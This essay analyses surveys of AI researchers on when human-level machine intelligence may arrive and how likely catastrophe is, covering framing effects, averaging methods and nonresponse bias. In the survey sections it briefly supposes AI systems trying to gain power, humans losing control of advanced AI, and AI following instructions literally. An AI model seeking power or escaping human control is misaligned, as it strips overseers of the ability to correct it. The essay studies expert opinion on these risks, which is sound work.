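The 50% date of 2047 is the year by which researchers' average estimate of the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, which doesn't mean that half of them expect HLMI by then. For example, if nine researchers give a 45% chance by 2047 and one gives 95%, the average is 50%, although nine of the ten think HLMI by that date is less likely than not.

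### Would another kind of average be better?

Adamczewski would take the median of the curves, using the middle respondent's probability for each year. This gives minorities with extreme answers little influence, so the probabilities are lower than the mean for the early years and higher for the late years. The forecast is therefore more confident, with most of the probability in a shorter span of time. He chose the median for its mathematical convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

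Some specialists in combining forecasts prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. However, the method doesn't work on this survey, because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such person pulls the combined result to that extreme.

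No method of averaging is clearly right here. The choice can move the headline date without a single respondent having changed an answer.

### How far apart individual researchers are

The raw answers to the 2023 survey, before any fitting or averaging, are more informative than the headline dates. Each cell in the table below gives the median answer, with the range of the middle 70% of answers in brackets.

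| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10% to 95%) | 10% (0% to 60%) |

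Respondents disagreed widely even when they answered the same question in the same format. Of those who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, about 15% said 2030 or earlier and about 15% said 2073 or later. Of those who gave the probability of HLMI by 2043, about 15% said 4% or less and about 15% said 75% or more.

A casual reader of the published charts can miss how much researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues draw a narrow band around the averaged curve and warn that it shows only how precisely they know the average opinion. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because their answers had converged. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

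The respondents do not seem fully aware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and only 10% said "a lot".

Neither respondents' years in the field nor their citation counts had a significant effect on the dates they gave. In the climate surveys, by contrast, agreement rose with expertise. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others did, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a gap in the same direction.

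Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues removed answers from around 200 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible (for example, a higher chance within 10 years than within 20). Many respondents probably gave a first guess in the minute or so that the question took. First guesses are sensitive to wording, and the answers in this survey varied greatly with how the question was worded.

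### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two formats should give the same result. Someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years.

In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20. Those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. After fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

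Since Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, the two groups should have held much the same views. The format itself therefore changed the answers, which is called a framing effect. The effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears for narrower questions. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

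Nobody has established why this happens. People asked for a year may pick a small round number, while people asked for a probability may avoid high ones, especially for an event that has never occurred. The years printed in the question could also influence answers by making a horizon such as 40 years seem reasonable. None of these explanations shows which format comes closer to what researchers think, and many researchers may have had no settled opinion to report.

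This problem doesn't explain the shift between 2022 and 2023. Even the format that produced later estimates gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than both formats combined gave in 2022 (37 years). Both surveys used the same mix of formats, and a bias that affects both years equally can't produce a difference between them.

### Every task or every job?

The largest framing effect is the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The dates given for a 50% chance of each were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

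The gap is also in the wrong direction, because consistent answers would date FAOL at the same time as HLMI or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a nurse or a judge does at work, apart from whatever requires a human as such, which both definitions exclude. FAOL's wording is also more lenient in one respect, since it requires only that suitable machines "could be built".

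The two questions went to different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But both groups were random samples of the same population, so the population as a whole gives inconsistent answers. The same inconsistency appears for single jobs. In Grace and colleagues' chart of milestones, HLMI comes before the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers, although HLMI would cover every task in both jobs.

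Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They mention several possibilities:

- Respondents may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the definitions make them.
- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The FAOL question came at the end of a series about jobs. Respondents first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go, and to estimate when that would happen.

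The instruction about disruption seems too weak to account for 69 years, unless respondents thought a catastrophe very likely. The series of jobs is a more likely explanation. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate are likely to think about obstacles, while those who read "every task" may think of the kinds of task on which AI has been improving. Many respondents also thought of work close to their own, whose difficulties they know best. Their answers about the last occupations fell most often under computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). An experiment could test this explanation by putting the same list of jobs before the HLMI question.

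*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a different explanation, that FAOL comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's definition explicitly excludes deployment: "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may still have made the same mistake, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, and it is reasonable to expect such a world long after the technology for it exists.

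Grace and colleagues estimated the date a third way, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. At a constant pace, an area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would take twenty years to cover all of it. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL.

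This somewhat supports the earlier date, particularly since most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, which the projection doesn't account for. But the support is weak, because human-level speech and image recognition don't make a machine that can do everything, and nobody knows how many other areas would have to reach human level before one could.

### Which date should people quote?

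The same survey produced very different forecasts depending on the question. When asked for a year, the typical researcher gave even odds that machines could do every task better than people by 2043. The typical researcher also gave a 10% chance that machines could do every job by 2073 when asked for a probability. Both are accurate summaries of the survey, so a speaker who quotes only one can make researchers seem to expect such machines much sooner or much later.

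Writers nearly always choose the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and 7 of them reported a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits the way 2047 has become known as the date experts expect. Some reports also get the figures wrong. *Futures with Digital Minds* gives the 2022 survey's HLMI date as 2050 instead of 2060, though it correctly reports a shift of 13 years to 2047.

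Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight and reporting two points on the resulting curve. Using the median, he gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines could do all tasks or all occupations, with the 50% point in 2073. He also wants writers to report how much the respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ran from 1% to 60%.

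Reporting two points of a forecast is better than reporting one, because "20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103" shows that the forecast covers most of a century, whereas "2073" suggests a precision that nobody has. Pooling the two questions is harder to defend, because it gives two contradictory answers equal weight when no evidence suggests that the truth lies midway between them. Adamczewski himself grants that a purist could call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". Reporting each question's date side by side, with its definition and the year of the survey, seems more honest.

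Because of this instability, the surveys cannot settle whether researchers expect machines to outdo people in the 2040s or in the next century. They do show that opinion moved sharply towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023, since the wording was the same in both years. They also show that a large share of researchers took an early date seriously in 2023. The median respondent who was asked about the next ten years gave HLMI a 10% chance, and about one in seven gave it at least 50%.

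### From better than people to vastly better

HLMI already means that machines *surpass* people at work, but many people who talk about surpassing human intelligence have something more dramatic in mind, closer to superintelligence. Grace and colleagues asked about that separately. Respondents were asked to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate the probability that AI would be "vastly better" than humans at all professions two years and thirty years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016.

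The typical respondent thus expected a long interval between the two events. Some theorists predict a much shorter one, arguing that once AI does nearly all research, it will speed up its own improvement, which could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median respondent put the chance of a dramatic worldwide acceleration of technology at 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

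If the 2047 date and the 60% figure are both right, there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and, if it arrives by then, a 60% chance of vastly superior AI within the following thirty years. Multiplying the two gives about a 30% chance of vastly superior AI by 2077, or slightly more if HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and be followed by fast progress. The same calculation with the FAOL date of 2116 gives about 30% by 2146.

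## How dangerous do researchers think it is?

Two large surveys give very different impressions of how worried AI researchers are. In October 2023, most respondents to the AI Impacts survey saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked another large group what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk.

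The 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people, so the same group of researchers could easily produce both.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Grace and colleagues asked nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Across 2,704 answers, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

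Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
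| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The often quoted range of "38% to 51%" comes from all four questions together.

The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Terrorists could also use it to design a virus, for example. The probability of extinction from losing control should therefore be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general, but the question about control produced a higher one in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the wording is the likely cause. People often judge a specific story they can picture to be more likely than the broad category it belongs to.

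The format of the question also seemed to affect the answers. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9%. When the same people answered one of the direct questions, their mean was about 17%. If anything, the first number should have been higher, because the first question assumed that HLMI exists and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction. Perhaps people gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to leave room for four others.

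The difference between 5% and 10% means little here, because a change in the question's wording can double the answer.

### Why the mean is three times the median

On the general question about AI advances, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Nine invented answers show how that can happen:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 75%

The middle answer is 5%. The nine answers add up to 144, so the mean is 16%. Four of the nine people, or 44%, gave at least 10%. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers see a 16% risk on average, or that nearly half see a risk of at least 10%.

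The mean is higher than the median because a probability can't go below zero. An answer of 0% is only 5 percentage points below the median, while the highest answer in the example is 70 points above it.

The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Because people like round numbers, the median can stay at 5% for a long time while opinion shifts on either side of it.

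It's not clear that researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023, though, because the answers to the direct questions hardly changed. The mean for AI advances in general went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Over the same period, researchers brought their forecast date for HLMI forward by thirteen years without becoming more pessimistic about the result.

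The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. But an official who wants one probability to act on, and has no reason to trust any respondent more than the others, should use the mean, which is 16%. That number depends heavily on a minority who gave very high estimates, and on whether they meant them literally.

### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though many of them also saw a real chance of disaster.

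Take Daniel, a hypothetical researcher who gives these probabilities:

- extremely good: 20%
- on balance good: 40%
- neutral: 20%
- on balance bad: 10%
- extremely bad: 10%

Daniel puts the chance of good outcomes at 60% and bad ones at 20%, so he is one of the 68% who think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. He is also one of the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

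Among the optimists, 48% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave "extremely good" outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

Other teams have found that a sizeable minority of researchers take catastrophe seriously, although the numbers vary. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes at only 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

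Experience made little difference to the answers in the AI Impacts survey. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance was 58% overall, 59% among people with more than 1,000 citations and 48% among those with at least twenty years in their field. People who had thought a lot about the subject were more worried. Their median answer on the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought about it little. This could be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

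Some 55% of researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. But when Grace and colleagues described a central worry of Stuart Russell's, that an advanced AI would follow instructions literally and miss what people meant, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. And 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

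Respondents were less convinced by one step in a prominent argument that AI could cause human extinction: that AI systems will try to gain power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some of the most advanced systems might have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to learn what concerns researchers raise unprompted. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024 on an online archive where many researchers post papers before peer review. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses.

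This survey's respondents did a wider range of work than the AI Impacts respondents. They included scientists who use AI as a tool in another field and social scientists who study it. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", followed by an empty box, and 3,718 people wrote something in it. The team first tried to sort the answers with software, found that unhelpful and did it by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a summer spent reading thousands of them. An answer could count towards as many as three categories. These are some of the results:

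| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with roughly 126 answers. No worry came close to a majority. More people were worried about hype than about extinction.

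The respondents were also positive about AI overall, with 87% saying that its benefits were greater than its risks or about equal to them, and 9% saying that the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater.

### Is 3% the right count?

The 3% depends on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control. The team counted advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The sample answer for disempowerment describes people losing power as AI becomes more capable and autonomous. In the AI Impacts survey, permanent and severe disempowerment counted as an outcome as bad as extinction.

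The five categories add up to 12%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one. That would put the combined group ahead of malicious use. But 12% is too high, because the sample answer for "advanced AI" is just "I think the most interesting one is AGI", and the one for alignment is about relying on AI for important decisions, which people already do. Merging the categories for harmful or careless use would also raise their share, to nearly 25% of answers.

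Another reason malicious use is hard to classify is that someone who wrote about "bad actors" could have meant phone scams or an engineered pandemic. Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific misuse. One respondent counted under malicious use did explain that they were worried about people using much "more 'stupid' AI", not about a rogue superintelligence.

Karanam accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. But by any reasonable count, most researchers named something else.

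Few respondents named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, even though about half agreed that AGI, which the survey did not define, is inevitable. The share was 5% among those who thought it inevitable, compared with 1% among the others. Those who thought it inevitable were also much less likely to name hype, at 2% compared with 10%.

The answers don't support O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. A person's main worry about AI today is weak evidence of what they expect it to become, and half of the respondents had just called AGI inevitable.

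### How both surveys can be right

Daniel, who gives extinction-level outcomes a 10% chance, might well answer "misinformation" to the UCL team's question. He sees faked videos every week and is sure there will be more. The catastrophe he has in mind is unlikely and may be decades away, and he has no idea what he could do about it. Because the question allowed only one worry, the results would not show his 10% estimate.

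People treat other risks in the same way. If you ask homeowners what worries them most about their house, many will mention the mortgage or the damp, and few will mention fire. Most of them still buy fire insurance, so their answers don't show that they dismiss the risk of fire.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might still name it as their main worry, because the loss would be so great. You therefore can't tell how likely people think a risk is from whether it's their main worry, or the reverse.

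The AI Impacts survey itself contains good evidence that people combine the two views as Daniel does. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. These are the five that the most people thought worthy of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
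- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI making economic inequality worse (71%)

A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals was not among the scenarios that concerned respondents most, although more than 30% were substantially or extremely concerned about each scenario on the list. The survey is famous for its extinction figures, but it found that researchers are more concerned about misinformation. Disinformation was again in the top three when the UCL team asked its respondents to choose from a list of possible harms.

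This probably explains most of the apparent conflict, but nobody can be sure how much, because neither team asked the same people for both a main worry and a probability. The surveys also reached different people, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the AI Impacts survey may have been skewed towards alarm.

### Should anyone ask for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask researchers for probabilities. They think doing so treats AI researchers as if they had special access to the future, which nobody has. Working on image recognition for years doesn't teach someone how likely human extinction is.

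They also object that a single number hides how varied and unsure researchers' opinions are. Two people who both answer "5%" may have different disasters in mind, different reasons and different levels of confidence. A respondent who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to ask about has no way to say so.

Their third argument draws on the sociology of technology, where earlier research suggests that the people closest to a technology are more aware of its uncertainties than those one step away. They sum this up as "distance lends enchantment" and therefore distrust confident predictions, especially from people with money or political influence at stake. When the team first published its results, it complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of opinion among researchers (Tech Brew, 2025).

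The point about special access is strong, and Grace and colleagues accept much of it. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that wording effects are a reason to doubt the answers. They defend the forecasts only as one piece of evidence among several, from people who know the technology well.

The complaint that numbers hide uncertainty is weaker. A headline that reports only the median does hide it, but the full answers show it, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The UCL team's question shows the variety of researchers' worries, but not how sure they are about them.

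The main reply to the UCL team is that policymakers need to know how big a risk is, and they cannot learn that from a ranking of worries. Even if every researcher named misinformation as the main worry, a government would not know whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten or one in a million, and it ought to act very differently in the two cases. Regulators in other fields often compare the estimated probability of a disaster with a limit on what society will tolerate. MIT Sloan describes a study of 272 experts that made this comparison for AI and found catastrophic risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

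But the available estimates may be unreliable, even if we need a number. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million.

An effect of that size would change a policymaker's priorities. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If the true chance were a tenth of that, the expected toll would be 40 million, and AI would still deserve enormous attention. If it were a millionth of 5%, the expected toll would be 400, and the government would do better to spend its money on road safety.

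AI researchers are used to working with probabilities, so the effect on them may be much smaller. A future survey could test this by showing half of its respondents the odds of a few familiar rare events before asking about extinction. If their median stayed near 5%, the case for taking that estimate seriously would be much stronger.

### Do researchers want AI to slow down?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The answers were split almost evenly, with about 35% choosing a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 30% chose "somewhat slower".

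The UCL team asked whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. These may be different people within the same group, since people who believe AGI is coming can react with either impatience or fear.

In November 2026, Sandle reported that a majority of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That would be a large shift from the 2023 survey if both surveys reached similar people and asked similar questions.

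## Do the people who answer speak for the field?

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI researchers, so anyone surveying them has to use a substitute, such as a list of people who published at a conference. Survey researchers call this list a sampling frame. It leaves out some researchers, and most of the people on it usually don't reply.

### Who gets an invitation

In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one journal. This limited the survey to people whose research had passed peer review, so it missed engineers at frontier labs who don't publish and anyone who happened to have no paper accepted that year. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that it also left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Many respondents were newcomers, and half had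 spent five years or less in their area of AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues drew respondents from a much wider group, the 165,226 people who wrote papers posted to an online archive under four AI headings. This helps include company researchers, who often post there. But a biologist who used image-recognition software for one paper counts as much as someone who designs language models. AAAI surveyed its own community, so it mostly missed researchers with no tie to a scientific society.

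The choice of frame can change the answers a lot. Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
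| Mailing list of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

The people at the AGI conferences gave the earliest date and put the probability of disaster four times as high as the Greek researchers did. They were also the most likely to reply, perhaps because Müller and Bostrom had hosted the conferences and knew many of them. They made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the respondents. The published mean probability of disaster was 18%. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations would have lowered it to about 12%.

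Attending a talk can be an even stronger form of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event in March. The speaker was Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who filled in a questionnaire both before and after the event gave a mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment of 50.5% the first time and 56.9% the second. The AI researchers who answered the question on which this one was based had given a mean of 16.2%.

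The event moved the mean by about 6 percentage points, but the audience's mean was 34 points above the AI researchers' before Soares spoke. Some of that gap has causes other than self-selection. Kestin and Soares asked their question more than two years after the researchers were surveyed, offered seven ranges instead of a blank box, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind. But a comparison within Harvard suggests that self-selection mattered a great deal. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

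About 72% of the people in the room filled in the first questionnaire, nearly five times the response rate in Grace and colleagues' survey. But a high response rate doesn't help much if the people asked don't represent the field.

### How far could the missing answers move the result?

For a large survey of researchers, nonresponse bias is the bigger worry. This is the error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 people in 2023, and 1,607 of those emails bounced or failed. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question.

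Everyone was asked about HLMI's long-run effects, and nobody could skip the question. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 57.8% (about 1,563) gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance.

The other 17,362 people on the list gave no answer. Without any assumption about their views, the share of everyone invited who would have said 5% or more could be as low or as high as this:

- If none of them would have said 5% or more, the share is 1,563 / 20,066 = 7.8%.
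- If all of them would have, the share is (1,563 + 17,362) / 20,066 = 94.3%.

Counting only the working addresses changes the range to between 8.5% and 93.8%.

The gap between the two limits always equals the share of people who didn't answer, which is 86.5% here. Inviting another 20,000 people would narrow it only if a larger share of them replied. The usual margin of error for 2,704 answers is about 2 percentage points either way, but that covers only chance variation in sampling, not the possibility that people who didn't answer think differently.

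Neither limit is plausible, but the calculation shows how different nonrespondents would have to be from respondents for a claim to fail. The statement "most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome" is true of the people with working addresses only if about 49% or more of nonrespondents share that view. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to hold it, the overall share would be 33%. For the share to fall below 10%, fewer than 2% of nonrespondents would have to hold it. "Most" could therefore be wrong even if the two groups differ only modestly, while "a sizeable minority" would still be true if they differed a lot.

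Each of the three versions of the direct question about extinction was shown to a random part of the sample, so each has fewer answers. Some critics took this to mean that only a fraction of respondents had been willing to answer. AI Impacts correctly replies in its methodology FAQ that nearly everyone answered one of the three versions.

### What narrows the range

Missing answers cause bias only if people's views affect whether they reply. Someone who ignores the email because she is on holiday makes the survey smaller but doesn't bias it. So it matters how much people knew about the survey when they decided whether to take part.

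The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the survey and that 492 of them left without answering anything. People could look at three pages before they had to answer a question, and the third page mentioned extinction, so some of the 492 may have left because it put them off. Among everyone who opened the survey, the share giving 5% or more would be 48% if all those who skipped the question about HLMI's effects would have given less than 5%, and 65% if they all would have given 5% or more. This range is far narrower than 8% to 94%, and it allows for everyone who opened the survey and was put off by what they read.

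About 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the survey, but some of them could have guessed what it would ask. The emails gave the names and affiliations of some of the researchers running the survey and linked to earlier, well-publicized rounds. In 2022, Katja Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and some with none. According to AI Impacts, the response rate before reminders was 8% to 9% for every combination of logos. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, but she would probably have noticed if the MIRI logo had made many more or many fewer people respond.

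Payment also helps, because it gives people who don't care about the topic a reason to answer. Grace and colleagues, whose survey took a median of 16 minutes, first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. That amount probably persuades a doctoral student more than a well-paid engineer, and AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

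Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps matter less because the groups did not give very different answers. Industry and academic respondents had the same median on the extinction questions, and highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about one in ten of either group. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so having too few of them would make the survey understate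 researchers' concern.

A stronger check would combine such characteristics and correct for them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had data on everyone it contacted, including their field, citations, years in academia and earlier use of AI. It used these to estimate each person's probability of responding, then gave more weight to respondents who had been less likely to reply. For example, if researchers of some type have a 5% chance of replying, each one who replies counts for about twenty. This weighting can't correct for differences missing from the data. A senior professor who dismisses AI risk and ignores the survey may have the same recorded characteristics as one who worries about it and responds.

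Another common check compares early answers with late ones. People who reply only after several reminders would have counted as non-respondents if the reminders had stopped sooner, so they may resemble those who never reply. Grace and colleagues sent at least four reminders but did not publish such a comparison. Müller and Bostrom tried something similar after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Of the three who did, two expected human-level machines earlier than both the mean and the median for their group, and the third gave a date between the mean and the median. Three answers are too few to settle the question, and the people most hostile to the survey are unlikely to be among them.

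### Did worried people answer more often?

AI Impacts accepts that researchers who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, leaving them out would lower the share of respondents who did so from 58% to about 53%.

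People who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median on the extinction questions as the whole sample, according to the FAQ. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the median, but it doesn't show that dismissive researchers answered as often as others. Researchers who find the subject silly have probably thought little about it, and they could be missing from that group too.

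There is a little evidence about people who refuse on principle. In 2024, Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not taken part. Only 12 did, and 2 of them wanted to prevent effects they expected the survey to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts suggests that such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents, and considers even that unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents in 2023 were objectors who would all have given less than 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the overall share would be 53%. If 2 in 12 were objectors, it would be just under 50%. Twelve people are far too few for an estimate, but here too a fairly small share of objectors would be enough to remove the majority.

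AI Impacts also defends its 15% response rate as typical. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26% but suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) invited researchers from similar conferences in equally vague terms, and only 6.2% ended up in its sample. So Grace and colleagues got a good response rate for this population. But a typical response rate doesn't show that a survey is unbiased, because other surveys with the same rate may be biased too.

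### Is the questionnaire slanted?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions in 2023 and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead of a survey on "How much should we worry?"

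Dietterich is right that the question behind the 58% assumed HLMI would exist. A researcher who thought HLMI impossible would still have had to say how it would turn out, so a headline that omits the assumption misreports the answer. But the three extinction questions did not make this assumption. A sceptic could have answered 0%, and if most respondents had done so, the survey would have been strong evidence against alarm, but the medians were 5% or 10%.

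His refusal also shows how the result could be biased. If many researchers who share his view declined for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. The number of people who opened the survey and left limits how many could have declined for this reason after reading the questions, as Dietterich did, but not how many deleted the email because they remembered an earlier round.

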